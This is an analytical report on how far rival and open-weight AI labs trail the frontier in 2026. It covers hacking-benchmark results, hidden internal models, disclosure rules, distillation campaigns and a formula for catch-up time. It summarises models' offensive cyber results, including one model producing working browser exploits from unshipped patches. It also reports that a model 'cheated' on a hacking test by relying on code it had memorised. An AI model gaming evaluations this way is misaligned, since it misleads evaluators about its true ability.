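Ten attempts per model is a small sample. If the nine successes on "The Last Ones" were divided at random between the two models, a split at least as uneven as 6 to 3 would occur more than a third of the time. The results on the second range make a real lead more likely. Neither range has staff or software defending it, so the results show which model is better at attacking weak networks but are weaker evidence about well-protected ones.

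### Why a jump may not last

When a leader releases a model seven months ahead of the trend, rivals may need more or less than seven months to match it. The trend describes how fast the best models improved in the past, and rivals may improve faster than that. Suppose the closest rival normally follows the trend two months behind. It will need nine months to match the leader's new model if it keeps to its old pace, but only two months if it makes the same jump.

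GPT-5.5 closed part of the gap in April, two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. On Epoch's trend line, the frontier would have reached GPT-5.5's level in late July and Mythos Preview's in early November, seven months after Anthropic's announcement. By that measure, GPT-5.5 was only three and a half months of ordinary progress behind Mythos Preview.

AISI similarly concluded from its own tests that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Large labs buy similar chips, hire from one another and try similar training methods, so their models may well improve sharply at about the same time.

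Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that in June, two weeks after Anthropic released Mythos 5, OpenAI had a more capable version of its specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which outperformed Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. Mythos 5 was only modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, so OpenAI had closed most of the April gap on those tests in about eleven weeks.

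Distance from the trend line doesn't show what caused a jump in hacking ability, though the lab that made the model knows more about the cause than outsiders do. If it was a larger training run, rivals with similar budgets may already have one under way, but the lead may last longer if it was an unpublished method.

### Open-weight models

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), AISI's first public analysis of the open-weight lag in hacking, compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with older closed models. On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. On "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

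AISI summarised these results as a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The new range is too short for DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose lag on whole attacks was more than seven months. On "The Last Ones", it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was behind the frontier in hacking at release.

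AISI considers the range results weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than short tasks. A model can also stall on a range either because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long job. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

Epoch's October estimate covers a newer model, GLM-5.3, which was released in August. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimates that it is about as good at hacking as the best closed models were six to seven months earlier, in January or February, before Mythos Preview. That lag is close to Lyptus's earlier figure of 5.7 months for open models in general, and longer than the four-month average on Epoch's general index.

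Anthropic reached a different conclusion about the same model. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived". The finding supported Anthropic's earlier argument for tighter control of such models, but it also meant that the company had largely lost its lead. The table compares GLM-5.3 with the two Mythos models, using Anthropic's test counts as reported by Kumari (2026) in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*.

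| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos model | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 84.5% | 83.8% (Mythos 5) | Z.ai |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits | 50 of 410 | 56 of 410 (Mythos Preview) | Anthropic |
| ExploitBench, average score | 54.4% | 78.0% (Mythos 5) | Z.ai |
| ExploitGym, tasks completed in six-hour runs | 130 | 247 (Mythos 5) | Z.ai |

In the two ExploitBench rows, the average score gives credit for each stage a model reaches, while Anthropic's count includes only complete attacks. GLM-5.3 was too close to Mythos Preview on complete attacks for the difference to mean much. It was well behind Mythos 5 on the average score and on ExploitGym, and Mythos 5's modest advantage over Mythos Preview probably doesn't account for the whole gap.

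Tests of whole attacks also suggest that GLM-5.3 had not fully caught up. The testing company Irregular gave it 13 scenarios, each a simulated attack with several stages, and it completed three of them at least once. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that this was Irregular's best result for any open-weight model. The result followed a progression that Irregular had seen in closed models since GPT-5.2, which came out eight months before GLM-5.3. Mythos Preview had completed 29.2% of its individual runs on the same benchmark, while GLM-5.3 completed 23% of the scenarios. The scenario measure is more generous because it counts a scenario as completed if any one of several attempts succeeds.

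Some of GLM-5.3's success at finding flaws may also come from memory. When Irregular planted vulnerabilities in publicly available code, it found that the model used code it remembered from training in about 80% of its successful runs. In some of those runs, the remembered code only confirmed what the model had already found, and closed models also use remembered code. Still, scores on well-known software may overstate how well any of these models can find flaws in code they have never seen.

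GLM-5.3 had therefore matched Mythos Preview at some kinds of exploit development, but it was probably still behind at complete attacks. Even a partial match has practical consequences. Analysts at Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks from Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. It did so for six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

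Another Chinese model, from DeepSeek, came close to a restricted closed model in tests by the company Vals. It completed an average of 73% of the tasks on two simulated corporate networks, according to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, a Russian-language news report. OpenAI's most advanced hacking model, Daybreak, completed 81%, but only trusted partners can use it. An attack cost $2 to $3 in tokens with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol.

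### Forecasts of when others would catch up

Forecasts of when rivals would match Mythos Preview cover different sets of rivals. SC Media reported in July that Anthropic expected many other companies to develop Mythos-class models within six to 12 months. Counted from the April announcement, that is between October 2026 and April 2027. The forecast does not separate closed labs from open-weight developers, and the terms "many" and "Mythos-class" are imprecise.

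SC Media's article also reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6, released the week before, had passed Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. This was only about three months after April, earlier than Anthropic's forecast implied. Z.ai also came close to Mythos Preview on complete exploits before October. But two developers are hardly "many", so the forecast could still prove right as worded. A software company that read it as a promise of six months before rivals caught up would have had about half that time before a rival closed lab passed Mythos Preview on a major test.

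The best guides to when open-weight models would catch up were estimates of their existing lag. Adding Lyptus's estimate of 5.7 months to the date of the April announcement gives late September. Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, said in June that open-source models might be only five to seven months behind the leading systems (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*), which gives early September to early November. Both calculations assume that open-weight developers would match the April jump as quickly as they had matched earlier progress. AISI warned in July that its measurements could not predict whether they would.

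Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports, published its parameters after two weeks of safety tests with selected partners. The release came less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If Anthropic's count of complete exploits is the right test, an open-weight model caught up slightly earlier than either estimate implied. On Epoch's broader index, GLM-5.3 had not reached Mythos Preview's level. The estimates were roughly right about when comparable exploit skills would appear, but too early if a match means equal ability across all kinds of hacking.

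Judgements based on the best open-weight model at the time went out of date faster. In July, Semgrep's co-founder Drew Dennison told SC Media that "nothing open-weight is close" to Mythos's ability to generate exploits. Kimi K3's 32% on ExploitBench supported his claim. About four weeks after Kimi K3 came out, Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3, which closed half the gap to the American average of 76.2%. Z.ai ran its own test, so the two scores may not be fully comparable, but a defender relying on Dennison's assessment would have had to revise it within weeks.

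### What the biology evidence allows

Anthropic also restricts its models' help with sensitive biology, but public evidence does not support a similar estimate of how far behind rivals are in that field. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models now do better than people with PhDs at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. This shows that the best models have passed a human standard, but not when each developer's models passed it or how far apart two models are once both have done so.

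CAISI's biology result for GLM-5.2 concerns its safeguards, which blocked fewer sensitive questions than those of the American models used for comparison. A model that refuses less often can answer more such questions even if it knows less, so the result can't show how many months behind GLM-5.2 is.

AISI says that its hacking results can't be used to infer anything about other capabilities. The general index is also an unreliable substitute. When GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out, one had a longer lag in hacking than on the general index, and the other had a shorter one. To estimate a biology lag, testers would have to give the same tests to successive closed and open-weight models and record when each group first reached a given score. They would also need tests of practical laboratory work, since a model that answers questions well may be less useful to someone trying to carry out an experiment.

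## What unreleased models do to the estimate

Benchmark lags, in hacking as in general ability, run from one release date to another. To get from there to the development lag, an analyst has to allow for each lab's holding time, the interval between finishing a model and releasing it. Each lab's release date is its finishing date plus its holding time, so subtracting the leader's release date from the follower's gives

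release lag = development lag + (follower's holding time − leader's holding time)

Suppose a leader finishes a model on 1 January and holds it back for six months, until 1 July. A follower finishes an equivalent model five months after the leader, on 1 June, and releases it a month later, also on 1 July. The release lag is 5 + (1 − 6) = 0 months. The two labs look level on a public leaderboard, although for five months only the leader had the capability.

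If both labs had held their models for six months, the public would still have seen the correct five-month lag, but later. Holding times distort the estimate when they differ, as they do when one lab withholds a model and its rivals don't.

Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, according to *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos*, a blog post about the company's disclosures. Its first public model of that class, Claude Fable 5, came out 105 days later, on 9 June. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which has nearly the same ECI score as Fable 5, on 23 April. Judged by release dates, OpenAI was 47 days ahead, but by 23 April Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for 58 days.

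### What is known about internal models in 2026

The best-documented internal model is Anthropic's Model 2. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists it among the models in use by 15 July. In the newsletter review *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz reports that Model 2 was 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on Anthropic's own capability index, and interprets this as about a month of progress. Mowshowitz also reports that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5.

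These scores are hard to convert into a lead over other labs. Anthropic uses an internal version of the ECI and distinguishes it from the public leaderboard, so Model 2's score can't be placed directly on Epoch's scale. Mowshowitz also suspects that 1.5 points is too low, because Anthropic may not have given an internal tool all the general skills of a product. The research test suggests a larger improvement in the work of developing the next model. But Mythos 5 scored below the older Mythos Preview on that test, so a gap of a few points on it may not reflect overall ability.

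In Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, Anthropic says Model 2 is one of the exploratory versions it routinely trains and does not intend to release. Staff still used it "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data. A model like this can speed up research without appearing in a release-date comparison.

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), gives internal measurements of how well the company's models predict text. The measure, log-perplexity, is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower score is better. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports scores of about 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that began solving long-standing mathematical problems. If the logarithms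 are natural, as is usual, the two models typically gave the right token a probability of 40% and 47% respectively.

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that OpenAI's chart also includes its next internal model, which does better than GPT-6.2. The company's own data therefore show that it has gone further in private than in public, but not by how many months. On the same chart, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart and GPT-5.2 was far more capable. Most of the progress between them came from later stages of training, which the measure leaves out.

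Both labs have also announced mathematical results from unreleased models. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that an OpenAI model contributed to proofs of hundreds of problems. At Anthropic, a mathematician working with an unreleased Claude model proposed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers.

The largest claim about hidden models comes from the Axios report of 24 November, which drew on more than two dozen sources. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* summarizes the report as saying that the unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic are "far more capable" than the public ones. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that Axios does not name the employees. On the record, neither company's spokesperson said how large the gap is. OpenAI's said only that new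 safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic's said that the company might hold back even at a cost.

The labs have documented that stronger internal models exist, and have published a few scores and the mathematical results. The claim that these models are *far* stronger rests on unnamed sources. There are more than two dozen of them, but many may be describing the same few models, and worried employees are probably more likely to talk to a reporter. Model 2's index score is the only published number that compares an internal model with a released one on general ability. It indicates a much smaller gap, but it is four months older than the Axios report.

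### What outsiders and rivals can infer

Among people outside the labs, evaluators see the most of unreleased models. In November METR published a study of the pace of development at Anthropic, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the evaluators benchmark scores for unreleased models and let them interview staff. METR concluded that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. At 15 ECI points a year, holding a model back for three months hides nearly 4 points of progress. If that doubling applied to the ECI, the same delay would hide 7.5 points.

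Readers of the study still can't calculate how far ahead Anthropic is. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, said that it had redacted a lot, partly for commercial reasons and partly to avoid giving others a roadmap for going faster. Evaluators don't always get such access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of its August report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review, though it made no redactions. But if a lab can block a review, rivals can't infer anything from the absence of one.

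Scores that a lab publishes about its own models are good evidence that a model exists but weaker evidence of how capable it is. They are already out of date when published, since the August report stopped at 15 July. The lab may also be unsure how capable the model is. Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. The problem had begun by February. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's judgement of Claude Opus 4.6 rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

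Pachocki accepts that his figures show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but a competitor would struggle to place itself on the chart. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains that OpenAI measured its models on a fixed sample of company code, and that no other lab's figures are available. Rivals also use different mixtures of training data and different ways of dividing text into tokens. The figures are more useful for seeing whether OpenAI is speeding up than for comparing it with Google.

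A research result that no public model can reproduce is strong evidence of hidden capability, at least in that field. It can mislead if the lab used far more computing power than customers do, or published one success out of many attempts. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes a research run at Anthropic in which an unreleased model produced 31 million tokens in about 36 hours, roughly ten times what the most generous consumer plan allows in that time. That many tokens would cost about $1,250 at the highest public price, so a rival can spend the same amount on a public model and see how close it gets to the result. The evidence also depends on the result being correct, and mathematicians are still debating what the work on the Riemann hypothesis achieved.

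Rivals can also extrapolate from the time a lab took to release earlier models. Mythos Preview was in internal use for 42 days before Anthropic announced it, and for 105 days before the public could use a model of its class. But an average of these intervals leaves out models with no release date, such as Model 2, so it understates how much the lab is holding back. New safety requirements could also make the next interval longer than the last.

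A lab's spending on chips is some evidence of what it will be able to train, but much weaker evidence of what it has finished. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz quotes Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate and critic of Anthropic, who lists $500 billion of computing deals among the signs that the company is racing. But outsiders can't see how a lab divides its chips between customers and research, or how efficiently it uses them. A METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz's piece on perplexity thinks efficiency accounts for a very large part of the recent acceleration.

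Hiring and staff moves are even weaker evidence. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 more employees to safety projects, including some senior technical leaders. A rival could reasonably expect this to slow work on Anthropic's next model, but it doesn't affect the models Anthropic has already trained.

### What labs must disclose about internal models

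Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own set of safety rules, commits it to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Version 3.0, which applied when Anthropic started using Mythos Preview, also required an extra published discussion in two situations:

- when the company publicly deployed a model significantly more capable than those in the latest report
- within 30 days of determining that an internal model posed significant risks beyond those of its public models, a category that included any model deployed for large-scale, fully autonomous research

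Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which discusses Mythos Preview, appeared on 7 April, after the model had been in internal use for six weeks and many launch partners had been using it for several weeks. The blog post on Anthropic's disclosures argues that the partners' access was already a public deployment, so the discussion was late. Its best evidence is that Anthropic's system card seems to treat the April release as triggering the disclosure rule, although that release went only to selected organisations. The post argues that if access for 40 more organisations counts as public, there is no principled reason why earlier access for companies such as Apple and Microsoft should not. A commenter replied that "public" naturally means open to the general public, and that the passage in the system card may have survived from an earlier plan.

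The author is less sure that Anthropic missed the 30-day deadline. If the company had judged the model in scope on the first day, the discussion was due by 25 March. But the 30 days start when Anthropic decides this, and the policy sets no date for the decision. Anthropic described the overall risk from misalignment as "very low, but higher than for previous models", without saying whether the increase was significant.

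The charge about partner access is stronger because it relies on Anthropic's own apparent reading of its rule. But the gap in the 30-day rule matters more for estimating a lead. A lab could follow the policy and still use a stronger model for months before publishing anything about it. The duty to publish also depends on risk, so a more capable model may never trigger it if the lab judges the model no more dangerous.

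Legal duties reveal little more to rivals. California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, but it exempts those summaries from public-records requests. Calvin also complains that Anthropic's "frontier compliance framework", a weaker document that supplements its scaling policy, contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. If so, the company's firmest public commitments on internal models are in a policy that it can rewrite. On 2 April it reworded the policy's test for which internal models are covered, although any deadline counted from 24 February had already passed.

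### Turning holding times into a range

An analyst who doesn't know how long the labs held their models can still set limits by rearranging the formula:

development lag = release lag + leader's holding time − follower's holding time

The estimate for the spring of 2026 takes Anthropic as the leader and treats Mythos Preview, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro as equals, which is roughly fair for general ability. The release lag is −47 days, because OpenAI released first, and Anthropic's holding time is 105 days. The result then depends on how long OpenAI held GPT-5.5 Pro.

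| Assumed time OpenAI held its model | Which lab finished first |
|---|---|
| 0 days | Anthropic, by 58 days |
| 30 days | Anthropic, by 28 days |
| 58 days | Neither |
| 105 days, as long as Anthropic | OpenAI, by 47 days |

The upper bound on Anthropic's lead is more certain than the lower bound. The lead was longest if OpenAI released its model as soon as it was finished. In that case, it was 58 days plus any time between Anthropic finishing Mythos Preview and starting to use it. The lower bound depends on how long the analyst believes OpenAI could have held its model. Mythos Preview was better at exploit development, so Anthropic's lead in that skill was longer than these figures indicate.

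The same method gives a range for a typical lead. Records on the ECI stood for a median of about 3.5 months before another company beat them. If each lab could have held its model for up to 3.5 months, the development lag is between zero and 7 months. That range is too wide to be very useful, but both ends require one lab to release immediately while the other waits as long as Anthropic did with Mythos. If labs usually hold models for one to two months, the range narrows to between 2.5 and 4.5 months.

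A leader can estimate the lag more precisely than an outsider because it knows how long it held its own model. If it held its model for 1 month and its rival may have held its own for up to 3.5 months, the development lag is between 1 and 4.5 months.

The correction also lengthens the open-weight lag. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 a little over four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but 5.6 months after Anthropic began using it. For the exploit skills in which the two models were close, 5.6 months is roughly the upper bound on the development lag, because Z.ai may have finished its model before announcing it. If it finished a month earlier, the lag was 4.6 months.

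A leader that only wants to know when an equivalent will go on sale doesn't need to know the follower's holding time. The wait, counted from the day the leader finishes, is the release lag plus the leader's own holding time, provided the follower behaves as it did before. But a follower that has already finished an equivalent model can release it as soon as the leader makes an announcement, so a leader that needs a dependable head start should plan on the development lag alone.

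### Why a lab can overestimate its own lead

A lab's researchers use their own best model every day, but they know a rival mainly through the models it sells. The obvious comparison, between their internal model and the rival's public one, therefore includes the lab's unreleased progress but not the rival's.

Suppose two labs each sell a model that scores 160 and each have an internal model that scores 164. If scores rise by 15 points a year, each lab will compare its internal model with the other's released one and think it leads by just over three months, when the two are level. Neither can correct the other's mistake without revealing its internal model, which also makes it harder for them to agree to slow down together.

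A lab can reduce the error by assuming that its rivals hold models back for about as long as it normally does. In the example, that assumption removes the entire imaginary lead. It overcorrects when the lab is more cautious than its rivals, because they hold models back for less time. A lab can also underestimate its lead because its staff see all their own model's failures but only the results that a rival chose to publish. But a leader that has just finished an impressive model, and knows of nothing comparable on sale, is more likely to overestimate its lead.

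## How fast a follower closes the gap when the leader stops

A rival that is six months behind has stayed that close while the leader was publishing research, selling access to newer models and losing staff to competitors. Once the leader stops, the rival has less and less to copy, so how long it takes to catch up depends on how much of its progress comes from its own work.

### Where a follower's progress comes from

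A follower's own research depends on compute, the processing power it has for training and experiments, and on algorithmic efficiency, the capability it gets from a given amount of compute. Extra compute brings diminishing returns, and Gan assumes a lab needs four times the research compute to advance twice as fast. A follower with a quarter of the leader's research compute would then do its own research at half the leader's speed.

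The rest of its progress comes from diffusion. Published papers spare followers many failed experiments. Employees who change jobs take unpublished knowledge with them, and ChinaTalk's *How Diffusion Will Win The AI Race* argues that the West's lead in algorithms won't last, partly because individual AI developers have unusual autonomy. Distillation transfers skills by training one model on another's answers, and a thief can take the code or parameters directly. A follower also gains from knowing that something is possible. A lab that hears a rival's model can write working browser exploits may keep funding an approach it would otherwise have dropped after a few bad results.

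Some of these channels stay open after the leader stops. Followers can still use published methods and keep distilling any model that remains on sale.

### Calculating the catch-up time

Let G be the gap, in points on some index, when the leader halts. The follower's own research adds a points a month, and diffusion closes a fraction d of the remaining gap each month. Gan derives the catch-up time T in these steps:

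1. At first the follower gains a + dG points a month. Diffusion's part of that shrinks with the gap, until only a is left.
2. After t months, the remaining gap is (G + a/d) × e^(−dt) − a/d.
3. The gap reaches zero after T = ln(1 + u)/d months, where u = dG/a. The number u compares diffusion with own research on the day the leader halts.
4. Before the halt, the follower was keeping pace at a + dG points a month, so its lag was L = G/(a + dG) months.
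5. Dividing T by L gives T/L = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u)/u, which depends only on u.

Without diffusion the ratio is 1, so a follower six months behind catches up in six months. If the same follower takes 12 months, the ratio is 2 and u must be about 3.9. Diffusion was therefore supplying 3.9/4.9, or about 80%, of the follower's progress before the leader stopped, and closing about 13% of the gap each month.

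The follower gains most of the ground early. Suppose it starts 9 points behind and at first gains 0.3 points a month from its own research and 1.2 from diffusion. The gap is 5.3 points three months after the leader halts, 2.8 after six months and 1.1 after nine. If the leader assumed at six months that the average pace so far would continue, it would expect to lose its lead in under three more months, but it would actually have six.

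A leader that slows down without stopping keeps more of its lead. With the 6-month lag and 12-month catch-up time, the follower's own research runs at about a fifth of the leader's old speed, so the leader would eventually lose its lead only if it slowed to below that speed. At half its old speed, the leader would stay ahead indefinitely, but its lead would shrink from six months of progress at the old speed towards 2.2 months.

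### Where the 6 and 12 months come from

Gan's two figures come from an August 2026 post by Lifland and colleagues. They wrote that the American lead over China seemed to be about four to eight months, but estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. They said catching up would take longer than the current lead because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered, but they gave no calculation. Both figures are judgements about two countries, whereas a single American lab's closest rival is usually another American lab.

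Gan calls the diffusion share "model-implied", meaning it follows from the two judgements and the formula. The share is sensitive to both judgements. With a 12-month catch-up time, a four-month lead implies that diffusion supplies 94% of the follower's progress, and an eight-month lead implies 58%. Only the ratio of lead to catch-up time matters, so a six-month lead with a nine-month catch-up time would also imply 58%. Nobody has measured the share directly, so the 80% can't serve as independent evidence that China would need a year.

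### Withholding a model while developing the next

When a leader withholds a model, followers can't buy the model's answers to train on. They still know that it exists if the leader has announced it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. They can also still read papers, hire staff, and distil the leader's older models and other companies' models. According to NDTV, the major American labs launched or updated at least 10 to 12 models in September 2026, and ten Chinese companies launched 16.

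If withholding halves diffusion and the leader has also halted development, the catch-up time under the formula rises from 12 months to 16.3. In the fuller version of Gan's model, where the follower's own research speeds up as its compute grows and its models improve, it rises from 12 months to only 14.9, because the follower gets through the slow last stretch more quickly.

Neither figure applies to a leader that withholds a model and keeps developing. If withholding leaves diffusion unchanged, a follower six months behind still matches the withheld model in six months. In the constant-speed version of Gan's equations, the follower needs about 8.6 months if withholding halves diffusion, and seven if it removes only a quarter. Meanwhile, the follower falls further behind the leader's newest internal model, and with diffusion halved, that lag grows from six months towards 12.

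These calculations assume that followers keep learning from the leader's hidden progress through the remaining channels. If they learn little about a model they have never used, they will need longer to catch up. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on complete exploits, which suggests that direct access to the withheld model was not essential. But this result doesn't rule out distillation from other models, because by August Anthropic had been selling a restricted model of the same class for two months, and OpenAI had been selling GPT-5.5 since April.

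### Distillation by rivals in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) is the most detailed public account of distillation by competitors. The company accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

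Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the labs allegedly went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of ordinary customers. The labs' requests concentrated on coding, using software tools and multi-step reasoning. Besides collecting answers to train on, the labs could use Claude to produce tens of thousands of practice tasks for their own models. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme, and its own models could then learn from the grades.

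MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic found it. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A follower set up this way starts to benefit from a release within a day, but it gets no such benefit from a model the leader withholds.

Anthropic made these attributions itself and says it has high confidence in them, based on account data, network addresses and, in some cases, other companies' observations. The law and policy journal Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar accusation, telling a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to harvest outputs.

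Evidence from two companies makes it likely that the copying was real and large, but how many months it saved is much less clear. Anthropic says that the Chinese labs' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but that can't be inferred from a count of exchanges, and the company has an interest in the claim because it supports restrictions on chip sales to China. The three labs' exchange totals are also a poor guide to their strength. DeepSeek had the smallest total but was the first company to beat the score of OpenAI's o1-mini.

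### Estimates of algorithmic progress

A follower will eventually reach the leader's present level even if its compute never grows, because the training compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. Estimates of how fast it falls range from about threefold to 60-fold a year.

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 paper, also led by Ho, on models from 2012 to 2023. It covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In their 2025 paper on combining benchmarks, Ho and colleagues estimated a sixfold yearly fall, with a range from no improvement to 50-fold. To separate better methods from bigger training runs, they needed to know how much capability rises with compute when methods stay the same. They had enough data to work this out for only three families of Meta's Llama models. The first two implied yearly falls of fivefold and fourfold, and the third implied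 20-fold. The central estimate rose to ninefold when they tracked the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones.

The highest estimates come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes the later stages of training. For each level of capability, the author tracked how the least compute used to reach it fell over time. The median fall across levels was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement was 60-fold. The author forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

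These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI's comes closest to what a leader needs to know, because a follower can use any cheaper way of matching an existing model, including better late-stage training. In an exchange about the post, its author and Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who co-wrote Ho and colleagues' 2025 paper, agreed that the threefold estimate was too low for catch-up progress because it covered only pre-training.

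But the 60-fold figure is probably too high. In comments on the full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a reader objected that developers tune newer models more closely to benchmarks. Newer models also often reason at length before answering, which replaces some training compute with compute spent when they are used. For both reasons, the fall in training compute overstates the real gain in efficiency.

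The table shows how long a follower would need to match the leader's existing model if its own compute did not grow and it could use every efficiency gain.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Follower with a fifth of the leader's compute | Follower with a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 18 months | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 11 months | 15 months |
| 16-fold | 7 months | 10 months |
| 60-fold | 5 months | 7 months |

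A real follower would usually close the gap faster, because it also buys more chips. Distillation can speed it up further, and Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimate. An observed lag of six months is therefore compatible with several of these rates.

The gains also have to reach the follower. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models small developers that catch up through improvements available to everyone, but says that secret methods or proprietary data at the frontier could slow them substantially. There is some evidence of such secrets. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson compared the training compute of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 with their scores on one general-knowledge benchmark. Among smaller models, some developers got the same score with up to 61 times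 less compute than others. Progress shared by the whole field cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or by a factor of about 3.5 per year.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the possibility that better data explains more of the improvement than new algorithms do. It also warns that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates by close to a factor of ten. If data quality is the main cause, distillation matters more, because a stronger model's answers are a source of good training data.

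### Compute and export controls

At the frontier, compute has mattered more than secret methods. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of the best models' performance to their training compute, which grew by a factor of about 5,000 over their sample. They conclude that developers without access to growing amounts of compute are likely to fall behind. Their frontier result relies heavily on comparing one top model from 2023 with GPT-4.5, a 2025 model that was unusually inefficient for OpenAI. That lowers GPT-4.5's score for the compute it used, but the progress still came with a very large increase in compute.

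The United States had about five times as much AI compute as China around 2025, according to the AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, which still expected China to be only three to six months behind. A country's total is a poor guide to how much compute any one lab has, because many companies share it. Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5% to 10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. If China put more of its chips into a single project, its best lab could catch up without the country gaining any compute.

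These figures are hard to reconcile with the 12-month catch-up time. In Gan's main scenario, the follower's own research is as fast as the leader's would be with only 1.7% of its compute. If China has a fifth of American compute, or DeepSeek has a tenth to a fifth of OpenAI's, the same assumption about diminishing returns puts own research at roughly a third to nearly a half of the leader's speed. Gan also works out scenarios with stronger followers that are still six months behind:

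| Follower's own research, relative to the leader's | Share of its initial progress from diffusion | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
| 13% (main scenario) | 81% | 12.0 months |
| 27% | 61% | 9.1 months |
| 42% | 41% | 7.6 months |
| 71% | 0% | 6.0 months |

The compute figures best fit the second and third rows, which give a catch-up time of about seven and a half to nine months. Chinese labs may get less research out of each chip than this assumes, which would lengthen the catch-up time. But it would reach a full year only with that inefficiency or with much more diffusion than anyone has measured, so a leader planning a pause would be safer assuming eight months.

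Export controls, the American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, are one reason for the difference in compute. *2028*, an Anthropic essay on the competition with China, attributes the difference to these controls and to American and allied innovation, but says Chinese labs are "not far behind" in model intelligence. No published comparison shows how long the lag would be without the controls. In Gan's model, cutting the follower's research speed by 25%, which is meant to represent hardware restrictions, adds 1.5 months to the 12-month catch-up time. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months.

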